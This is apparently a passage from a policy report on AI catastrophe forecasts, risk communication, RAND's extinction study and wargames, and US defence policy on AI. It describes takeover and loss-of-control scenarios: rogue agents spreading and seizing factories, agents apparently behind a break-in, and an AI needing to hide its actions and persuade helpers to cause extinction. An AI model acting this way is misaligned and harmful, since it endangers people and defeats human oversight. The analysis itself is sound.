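The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's May and June 2026 forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute calls this a fivefold increase, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figure rises more than twelvefold.

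These forecasts are conditional, so a briefer who quotes "10%" alone is assuming rapid progress. Combining them into one number requires a probability for each scenario. With a 25% chance of rapid progress and a 75% chance of slow progress, ignoring anything in between, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is about 4%. The probability of rapid progress is also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, an introduction to the panel, had to correct its account of one question after readers complained. The institute had asked what share of panellists would later say that progress had been rapid, but had treated the answers as the chance of rapid progress. Someone who expects the panel to be divided, with a fifth saying "rapid", may still think rapid progress very unlikely.

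The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. The superforecasters gave this event a higher probability than the experts did, so they doubt the extreme outcomes rather than AI risk in general.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts assessed 24 AI risks, each expert covering only the risks within their expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible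 to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies added no new safeguards. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", and gives the definition of catastrophe used in the underlying MIT FutureTech survey only further down. MIT FutureTech sets out ten kinds of harm. More than a million deaths would qualify as a catastrophe, but so would a financial loss of more than $100 billion or a "total surveillance state". US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so a million deaths would be a loss of about $13 trillion,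 130 times the financial threshold.

| Survey | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% (median AI expert), 0.38% (median superforecaster) |
| 2026 panel | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (median expert) |
| 2026 panel | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% (median expert), 70% (median superforecaster) |
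| MIT survey | Dangerous capabilities cause a million deaths, a $100 billion loss or similar harm by 2030 | 21.5% (average expert) |

The last two rows use the same $100 billion threshold, though one calls the event a "major harm event" and the other a catastrophe. The 2026 panel gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2031. Applied to the 62% in the table, that gives a probability of about 16% by 2031, which is not far from the MIT figure. The two groups of experts may therefore agree much more closely than a comparison of 21.5% with 0.08% suggests.

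Several features of the MIT survey probably push its figures up. It reports averages, which a few extreme answers can raise. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the average is almost 10% but the median is 1%. Psychologists have found that people who divide probability among listed options tend to split it evenly, which would put 20% on each of five levels.

The survey gives a range of 16.9% to 26.4% around its top figure. This range shows how much the average might have varied with a different sample of similar experts, not where the true risk lies. Surveying a thousand more experts would narrow the range even if nobody had learned anything more about AI.

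A briefer also cannot combine the risks into one overall probability. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they did not ask about the total and the risks are probably correlated. Some of the risks also overlap. For example, an AI-designed pathogen could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

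Two surveys may not be independent of each other, either, because the same few hundred people write the reports, answer the questionnaires and cite the results. Many of the people who wrote the survey also served on its panel. Its co-authors include Chin, Janet Egan of CNAS and Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who was first author of the survey of security practitioners.

### The words analysts use for probability

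In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. The intelligence agencies now have a standard vocabulary. Intelligence Community Directive 203, in its 2015 version, ties each phrase to a range, and the AI surveys supply an example for most of them:

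| Phrase | Range | Example from the AI surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow (2%) |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid (10%) |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030 (21.5%) |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | The US, UK or EU restricts an AI model's first release on safety grounds by 2030 (50%) |
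| Likely, probable | 55–80% | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 (62%) |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | None |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | None |

The directive's probability terms work well for ordinary questions, such as whether a government will fall this year, but badly for catastrophes, because they don't account for the stakes. The chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette is about 17%, which falls in the "very unlikely" range.

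The US intelligence community's scale of probability terms has no phrase for chances below 1%. A 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that kills millions is serious, but an analyst who calls it "remote" puts it in a band that runs up to 5%, and one who keeps strictly to the scale has to leave it out or write the number. Britain's equivalent scale starts at zero and uses "remote chance" for anything up to about 5%, so it covers a 0.5% chance but describes it with the same phrase as a 4% chance.

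The choice of period can also change which phrase applies. A 0.5% annual chance comes to 4.9% over ten years ("remote"), 14% over 30 years ("very unlikely") and 22% over 50 years ("unlikely").

For risks like these it is better to give a range in numbers, say where it comes from, and state the confidence separately. Confidence describes how good the evidence is, and the directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. "Low confidence" in a 5% risk means that the true figure could be much lower or much higher, whereas a tired reader may take it to mean that the risk is low. A briefer could write:

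In a mid-2026 survey, the median AI expert put the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 1 in 50 to 1 in 10, depending on how fast AI progresses. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament thought extinction much less likely than AI experts did. We have low confidence in all these figures because there is no record to check them against.

### Deciding without an agreed number

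An official often needs to know only whether the probability is above or below a certain level. A measure is worth its cost when

probability × loss × share of the risk removed > cost

Suppose a programme to test AI models costs $2 billion, a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and the programme would remove 5% of the risk. The programme breaks even if the probability of catastrophe over its life is 0.4%, which is $2 billion divided by 5% of $10 trillion. An official who puts that probability at 0.5% and a colleague who puts it at 5% should therefore both approve the funding, despite their disagreement. If the programme would remove only 1% of the risk, the break-even probability rises to 2%, and only the colleague should approve it.

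The share of risk removed therefore matters as much as the probability, though people argue about it far less. The MIT survey has one of the few estimates. Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts to suppose that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities then fell from 21.5% to about 12%, a reduction of roughly 44%. But the efforts were left undefined, so each expert imagined a different package, and the 44% doesn't correspond to any specific package a minister could fund.

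The formula also fails for very large losses. If human extinction counts as a loss of a trillion trillion dollars, almost any measure passes, even a fanciful one, and so does a measure that would undo it. It is then more useful to compare measures by how much risk each removes per dollar and to ask whether any could make things worse.

RAND has generally avoided basing its advice on a probability, and Willis and colleagues gave none for AI because they had too little evidence. Michael Vermeer, a RAND physical scientist, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%. His team doubted that such figures would help anyone make policy or reduce risk. That doubt is reasonable, because the range could justify either doing nothing or starting an emergency programme.

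Robert Lempert, a co-author of the 2024 assessment, helped develop an alternative at RAND called robust decision making. Analysts work out how each policy would do in many possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. They prefer a policy that does tolerably well across the range to one that does best in the future they expect. They can compare policies by regret, the difference between how well a policy does in a given future and how well the best available policy would have done in the same future.

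In this invented example, the figures are total costs in billions of dollars, counting both the policy and the damage:

| Policy | AI stalls | Criminals misuse AI widely | A company loses control of a system | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing more | 0 | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Build the means to shut down rogue systems | 10 | 110 | 100 | 60 |
| Harden infrastructure and add backups | 20 | 50 | 150 | 50 |

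Hardening infrastructure has the smallest maximum regret, although it is the best choice in only one of the three futures. Nobody had to estimate how likely each future was, but someone had to judge which futures to include and how bad they would be. A sceptic can fairly ask why the table includes loss of control but not, for example, an invasion from space. The result also depends on the damage assumed. If a loss of control did ten times as much damage, the shutdown policy would have the smallest maximum regret by a wide margin.

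People often call the measures from this sort of analysis "no-regrets". In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists held a meeting with Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu to discuss which such measures the US government could take. Vermeer's list includes fewer nuclear weapons, better pandemic surveillance, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, and AI safety research, which he thinks would also reduce smaller and more certain harms. He rejects stopping AI development because people would lose benefits they care about to avoid something highly uncertain. Someone who puts the risk at 10% may not accept that reasoning, so this decision, unlike the others, depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

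A measure also has to be feasible. In early 2025, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts to rate 11 types of law and policy for desirability and feasibility. Voluntary safety standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks were rated highest, and mandatory audits were among the lowest. The security practitioners surveyed in 2026 rated independent testing the most effective safeguard, but they were asked what would work, while the earlier group also considered what the US government was likely to do.

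### Compton's limit

Arthur Compton's decision in 1942 has become the standard example of an official setting a limit on catastrophic risk. That July, theoretical physicists meeting in Berkeley discussed Edward Teller's worry that an atomic bomb might set off a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to tell Compton, who ran that part of the bomb project. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton recalled agreeing that nobody should ever build the bomb unless the calculations reliably showed that this could not happen.

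The number comes from a 1959 magazine article, not the memoir. The novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, wrote there that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. No wartime document with such a figure appears to have surfaced. Hans Bethe, who did much of the early calculation, later said the physicists had found the reaction to be impossible, and denied that they had been weighing a small probability. In a 1946 Los Alamos report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller concluded that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, but they still recommended more work on the question.

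The worry and the calculations are well documented. The account of the Michigan meeting comes from Compton's own recollection, and the limit of three in a million comes from one interview 17 years later. The story that the odds came in just under the limit is probably legend.

The story is still useful because Compton seems to have decided how much risk he would accept before he had the estimate, which is good practice for any official. Max Tegmark, among others, has urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a very powerful system. The practitioners who chose the lowest option in the 2026 survey wanted the risk kept below 1%, which is more than 3,000 times as high as Compton's limit, if he ever set one.

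### RAND's study of extinction

Vermeer led a RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that asked how AI could cause human extinction rather than how likely it was to do so. He says the team of three, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove this. They assumed an AI that had the goal of killing everyone and examined only whether it could succeed. They excluded disasters that left survivors able to rebuild.

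They looked at three technologies:

- **Nuclear weapons.** The world has about 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI fired all of them, the team thought some people would survive, because humans live in too many places and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100%, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
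- **Changing the climate.** Ordinary global warming would not be enough. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, and a few hundred megatons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the weight of plastic that people make each year.

The hypothesis therefore did not fully hold. Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI would be immensely hard to bring about but is not absurd. The AI would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant weapons or factories, persuade people to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed. He thinks none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

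The RAND team reasoned from published science about whether AI could cause human extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes the study as wargames and simulations, which wrongly suggests that players or computers tried out the attacks. Reasoning from published science can show whether a route to extinction is physically possible, but not how likely anyone is to take it. It also covers only known technologies, whereas people who fear superintelligence mostly fear that it would invent something else. An AI that started a nuclear war and killed billions would count in this study as a failure to cause extinction, so "RAND found that AI can't wipe us out with nuclear weapons" is a poor reason for a defence ministry to relax.

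The four requirements are probably the most useful part for an official, who can watch for them. They are probably linked, since a system capable enough to run factories in secret would likely be persuasive too. If each had a 10% chance of being met and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.01%. If the first had a 10% chance and each of the others then had an even chance, it would be 1.25%, or 125 times as high.

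### Why a good story feels likely

Adding a detail to a story often makes it seem more probable to listeners, although it can only lower the story's probability or leave it unchanged. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The typical answers were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together, although the second event is only one of the ways the first could happen. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the break easier to picture and so seem more likely.

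A briefing on AI can easily do the same. Suppose there is a 4% chance that AI agents cause a deadly infrastructure failure in the next ten years. If such a failure has a 30% chance of involving agents from a Chinese laboratory and an independent 5% chance of starting in Los Angeles, the chance of a failure with both details is 0.06%. Yet a well-told account of that scenario, with dates and street names, will frighten people more than the 4% estimate.

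A briefer can guard against this by asking officials to estimate the likelihood of the general event before they hear the story, and by telling two or three very different stories that lead to the same outcome. The details are still useful because "a deadly infrastructure failure" is too vague to plan for, whereas a planner told that delivery robots have stopped obeying commands will soon want to know who can switch them off.

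### Exercises with officials

RAND uses its "Day After" exercises to put that sort of question to people who might have to answer it. By late 2025, it had run 52 sessions of nine scenarios about advanced AI, according to Girven, a RAND researcher. Each session lasts two hours. Players act as members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser.

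*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that began in spring 2025. In the first half, a cyberattack hits autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and utilities across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later in the story, investigators find that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and they don't communicate.

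Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, some of whom had held very senior posts, including deputy secretary. Eleven of the 17 were in the fourth session, so in the other three, mostly analysts from RAND and elsewhere played the roles of officials.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first few days could be disastrous. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 suggests that this uncertainty about who was responsible is realistic, since OpenAI took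 a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

In the second half of the exercise, every group wanted to strike back at the AI, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would also destroy many unrelated electronics. Every group also wanted a back channel to Beijing to be already in place. Some players wanted citizens to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that they would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

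The players also listed steps they would take regardless of who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses. That description fits strengthening defences, but isolating a data centre because of a false alarm could cut a hospital off from its records. The players asked for better estimates of the side effects of emergency measures.

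A game like this is good at finding gaps. If players in every session want to shut down specific machines but none knows who has the authority or the means, someone can check whether the real government knows. The game is not evidence that the crisis is likely. The designers wrote the rogue AI into the second half, so the players' conclusion that the country needs a plan for rogue AI follows largely from the script. The designers also offered the players courses of action and adjusted the scenario between sessions. A two-hour game also doesn't show what the same people would do with real lives and careers at stake.

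Smith and colleagues plan to rerun the scenario to test whether additions would help, such as a fast way to attribute the attack. That would be closer to an experiment, especially if they randomly chose which groups received the additions.

RAND's other scenarios lead players to propose different measures. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports proposals for better biological surveillance, monitoring of how AI spreads, and more counterintelligence. Players in a game about viruses could be expected to ask for such measures, so a treasury official should be wary of any department that presents only the exercise about its own subject.

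European exercises have involved more of the relevant officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in an AI crisis. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, joined the think tank CIGI in a similar full-day exercise on AI and security. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary but recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, partly because they are increasingly plausible. The scenarios may well be growing more plausible, but the evidence for that has to come from what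 AI systems have done outside the exercise.

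## What the framings have done to United States defence policy

Most disputes over American defence policy on AI since 2021 have ended the way promoters of the race framing wanted, but this does not show that they caused the policies. Companies that sell AI to the Pentagon wanted rapid adoption for commercial reasons, and Donald Trump returned to office in 2025 promising to remove his predecessor's rules on AI. Any study of whether briefings about AI risk change policy has to separate their effect from that of these commercial and political interests.

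### A test for influence

Three questions help:

1. Did the people who wrote the policy use terms that belong to the framing and to little else?
2. Does any known link connect them with the people who promoted the framing?
3. Would commercial or party interests have produced much the same policy anyway?

The evidence for influence is strong if the answers are yes, yes and no. It is partial if one answer is different or unknown, and weak if two or more are.

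Each question can mislead. An official may borrow a framing's vocabulary to reject the framing. A minister may have hired an adviser who already agreed with him and so did not need to persuade him. A determined critic can find an interest behind almost any policy, so an interest should count only if it explains the policy's details as well as its general direction. The test also measures influence on documents, which a department can ignore.

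### The 2021 commission and the chip controls

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Eric Schmidt as chair and Bob Work as his deputy. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI. They wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's. They opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons but wanted the government to affirm publicly that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

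The commissioners supplied draft legislation with their proposals, and Congress passed many of them in the annual defence acts, so the answers to the first two questions are clearly yes. The third is harder to answer. Executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle sat on the commission, and their companies stood to gain from more government spending on AI, so the evidence is partial. When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt founded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project.

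The evidence is stronger for the export controls of October 2022, when the Commerce Department cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had told a conference run by Schmidt's new organisation that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, had by then worked on technology policy in Biden's White House. The controls went against commercial interests, because American chipmakers lost sales in one of their largest markets. In imposing them, the government set aside an older argument that sales to China helped to pay for the research that kept American companies ahead.

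Biden tightened export controls on AI chips twice and extended them to most of the world in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped the worldwide rule that May. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Supporters of these sales also talked about a race with China. They argued that Chinese companies would stay dependent on American chips if they could buy them, and would otherwise build their own. Persuading officials that they are in a race therefore doesn't settle whether they should sell chips to China.

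### The 2024 memorandum

The misuse and loss-of-control framings had their best result in October 2024, when Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI. He told the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to arrange voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. The testers were to check whether a model could help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons. They were also to check whether it could act maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models that could.

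Those last two checks come directly from research on loss of control, and it is hard to see a commercial reason for them. Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety, had become known for that research. The evidence that these framings influenced policy is strong, but they did not replace the race framing. Biden also ordered agencies to adopt AI faster, and the memorandum's title begins with American leadership.

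The memorandum lasted 19 months. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, reports that Trump rescinded and replaced it in June 2026, along with its associated guidance. That guidance had banned using AI to remove humans from decisions about nuclear weapons. Congress had put a similar principle into the defence act of December 2024. A president cannot rescind that act by memorandum, but advisers can expect to argue again under the next president for any provision that is only in a memorandum.

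### Opposite instructions, three weeks apart

Trump made the race framing official in his first week back in office. His executive order of January 2025 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025).

Congress was more cautious in the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. It told the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast the development of systems more advanced than today's, including AGI. It must compare American progress with that of rivals and propose how the department could adopt such systems while limiting their risks. Its report is due at the end of January 2027.

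People who think AI is mostly hype rarely use the term AGI, so its appearance in a defence statute suggests that someone who takes advanced AI seriously helped draft it. It is less clear who persuaded the legislators, and the evidence is partial because no company obviously profits from the committee. The committee can study and recommend, but it cannot stop the department from buying or fielding a system.

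On 9 January 2026, three weeks after Trump signed the act, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy for the Pentagon, in which he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth used "alignment", a term from research on loss of control, to rank that concern below speed, so a word search would wrongly count the strategy as a success for that framing. He did accept that the risk exists, so a briefer could still discuss it with him.

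Hegseth did not estimate either risk, and his sentence might well be right about a system that schedules engine repairs but badly wrong about one that picks targets near a nuclear-armed rival. Suppose six months of testing would lower the chance of a serious failure from 4% to 1% for each system. If a failure of the repair system costs $10 million, testing saves $300,000 on average, and six months without the system could easily cost more than that. If a failure of the targeting system could cost $1 trillion, the same testing saves $30 billion.

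The strategy's practical instructions matter more than that sentence. Hegseth wanted the armed forces to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He set up a board that could waive the department's internal requirements, and he wanted contracts with AI companies to allow "any lawful use". These instructions put the race framing ahead of the concern about unreliable systems, which is a reason to test them in the field first. The evidence that the race framing caused these instructions is only partial, because AI suppliers and a party opposed to regulation would have wanted much of this anyway.

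The practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues would not make general-purpose, highly autonomous systems a priority, according to the survey's foreword. Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, wrote the foreword with Philip Reiner. They regard the gap between what practitioners believe and what their institutions do as the survey's most important finding.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

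The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" led to a public dispute with Anthropic, whose models were running on the Pentagon's classified networks under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted both restrictions removed. Dario Amodei refused in February 2026, arguing that current AI was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, and that the law on surveillance had not caught up with what AI could do.

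Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for illegal surveillance and that Congress and the president, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces may do. Their strongest argument is that a commander cannot go into an operation wondering whether a company in San Francisco will object. Amodei's strongest argument is that the company that builds a model often knows better than its customers how the model fails.

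This dispute does not fit neatly into any of the six framings that governments usually hear. Amodei presented the problem as unreliable AI, and officials presented it as a question of command. They could have accepted everything he said about reliability and still rejected his terms, because they disagreed with him about who should judge reliability.

On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant mainly for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. By then the administration was turning its argument about command into general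 policy.

### The June 2026 memorandum

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as a way to speed up AI adoption while keeping systems "robust, steerable, controllable". GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a second aim of protecting the models and their data centres from foreign theft and manipulation.

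Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a legal summary, sets out the memorandum's four "pillars":

- **Adoption.** Agencies must remove barriers to AI and work closely with companies to get the newest models quickly.
- **Adaptation.** They should adapt commercial and open-source models from many suppliers and share the results.
- **Assurance.** AI must be reliable and controllable, and contracts must ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change a system.
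- **Accountability.** Agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for the rules on privacy and civil liberties.

The assurance pillar changes what "control" means. Trump's memorandum keeps the researchers' idea that people must be able to correct or stop an AI system, but adds that the government must have control and the supplier must not. These requirements can conflict, because a developer that notices a dangerous fault may be the first to know how to switch the model off, just as OpenAI was best placed to contain its own agents in July. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that suppliers may still disable or degrade a system with federal approval, so the safeguard depends on how fast an official can give that approval.

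The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. There is strong evidence that the argument about command shaped these clauses. Their wording matches the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic, and the same administration issued them three months later. The clauses bind every supplier, so hostility to Anthropic does not explain them, though it might explain why the administration punished that company. Pressure from suppliers does not explain them either, because no supplier would have asked for them.

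Giovanni Rocco of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the memorandum's updated policies and plans for more technical staff (*White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*). EPIC, a privacy group, considered its assurances about constitutional rights lip service (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* treats the memorandum as part of a wider effort to roll back Biden's oversight rules and keep the US lead over China.

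The misuse framing did better in a separate order that Trump had signed three days earlier. Executive Order 14409 tells agencies to protect federal networks against AI-assisted attacks and to work with companies on security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. It came about two months after the British tests of Claude Mythos Preview, so a link is plausible but unproven. The administration's voluntary scheme for advanced models is partial evidence of a link, because an administration that disliked regulation would not otherwise have been expected to set up even a voluntary one.

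### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme that he compared to the Manhattan Project. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order No. 14363. Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the energy secretary to build a shared computing platform from resources that include the national laboratories' supercomputers. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the aim is partly to "win and stay ahead in the AI race".

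The evidence that the race framing produced the programme is weak. The Energy Department had proposed something similar in July 2024, under Biden. That plan also combined the laboratories' data and supercomputers to build AI for science and security, and it gave "safe, secure, and trustworthy" models as much emphasis as computing power. The laboratories and the companies that sell them computers stood to gain from such a programme under either president. The race framing did change how the White House presented the idea, and it made the language about trustworthy models less prominent.

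| Policy | Framing that won | What it displaced | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 commission | Race | A ban on autonomous weapons | Partial |
| 2022 chip controls | Race | Trade as a source of research money | Strong |
| 2024 memorandum | Misuse and loss of control, alongside race | Little | Strong |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | AGI as a risk to plan for | Nothing | Partial |
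| January 2026 strategy | Race | Testing of unreliable systems before use | Partial |
| Order 14409 | Misuse | A hands-off approach to cyber risk | Partial |
| June 2026 memorandum | Race and government command | Limits set by suppliers | Partial for race, strong for command |
| Genesis Mission | Race | Emphasis on trustworthy models | Weak |

### Human control of weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, has never banned machines that kill without a human decision, though people often mistake it for a ban. The 2023 version allows such weapons if senior officials review them first and commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

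In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The new version is meant to keep up with fast-changing AI and ensure that systems "respect the chain of command". That phrase does not settle whether humans will have more control or less, because a system could respect the chain of command by waiting for an officer to approve each target, or by attacking anything within an area that an officer had approved a week earlier. Briefers who quote the directive will need to check which version is in force.

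Members of Congress have tried to put human control into law. A 2023 bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons never passed on its own, but the defence act of December 2024 adopted part of its principle as a statement of policy. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a bill that would have required human authorisation for lethal force by autonomous weapons. In June Senator Mark Kelly secured a provision in the Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) also reports that the committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

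The same committee wanted both more autonomous weapons and more control over them. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the committee's draft would let the Pentagon create a separate combatant command for autonomous systems. The draft would also have the department build a common system for deploying AI agents.

The House passed its own version on 22 July. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, that version would require the Pentagon to record, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development through to operation. Unlike the register that Ortega proposes, these records could include a case like the false report about the Chinese ship.

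Worry about AI is probably not the only reason for these provisions. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both versions as attempts by Congress to limit the Pentagon's power after disputes over the Iran war and the firing of senior officers. Legislators who distrusted Hegseth had a reason to restrict his weapons whatever they thought of AI, so there is at best partial evidence that any warning about AI produced the provisions.

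Their fate has also depended on matters other than AI. On 14 July the Senate failed to open debate on the bill, by 50 votes to 46. Democrats opposed the motion, and their leader cited Iran and the level of spending. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong limits. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, which left the act's future uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

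Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* shows that negotiators were still working on a final text in late November, so neither Kelly's provision nor the incident register was law. Any bill that has not passed dies when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than six decades, so it will probably pass this one, with or without the AI provisions. If Congress drops Kelly's provision, the main rule on human control will still be a directive that the secretary can rewrite without a vote.

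### "Super Intelligence"

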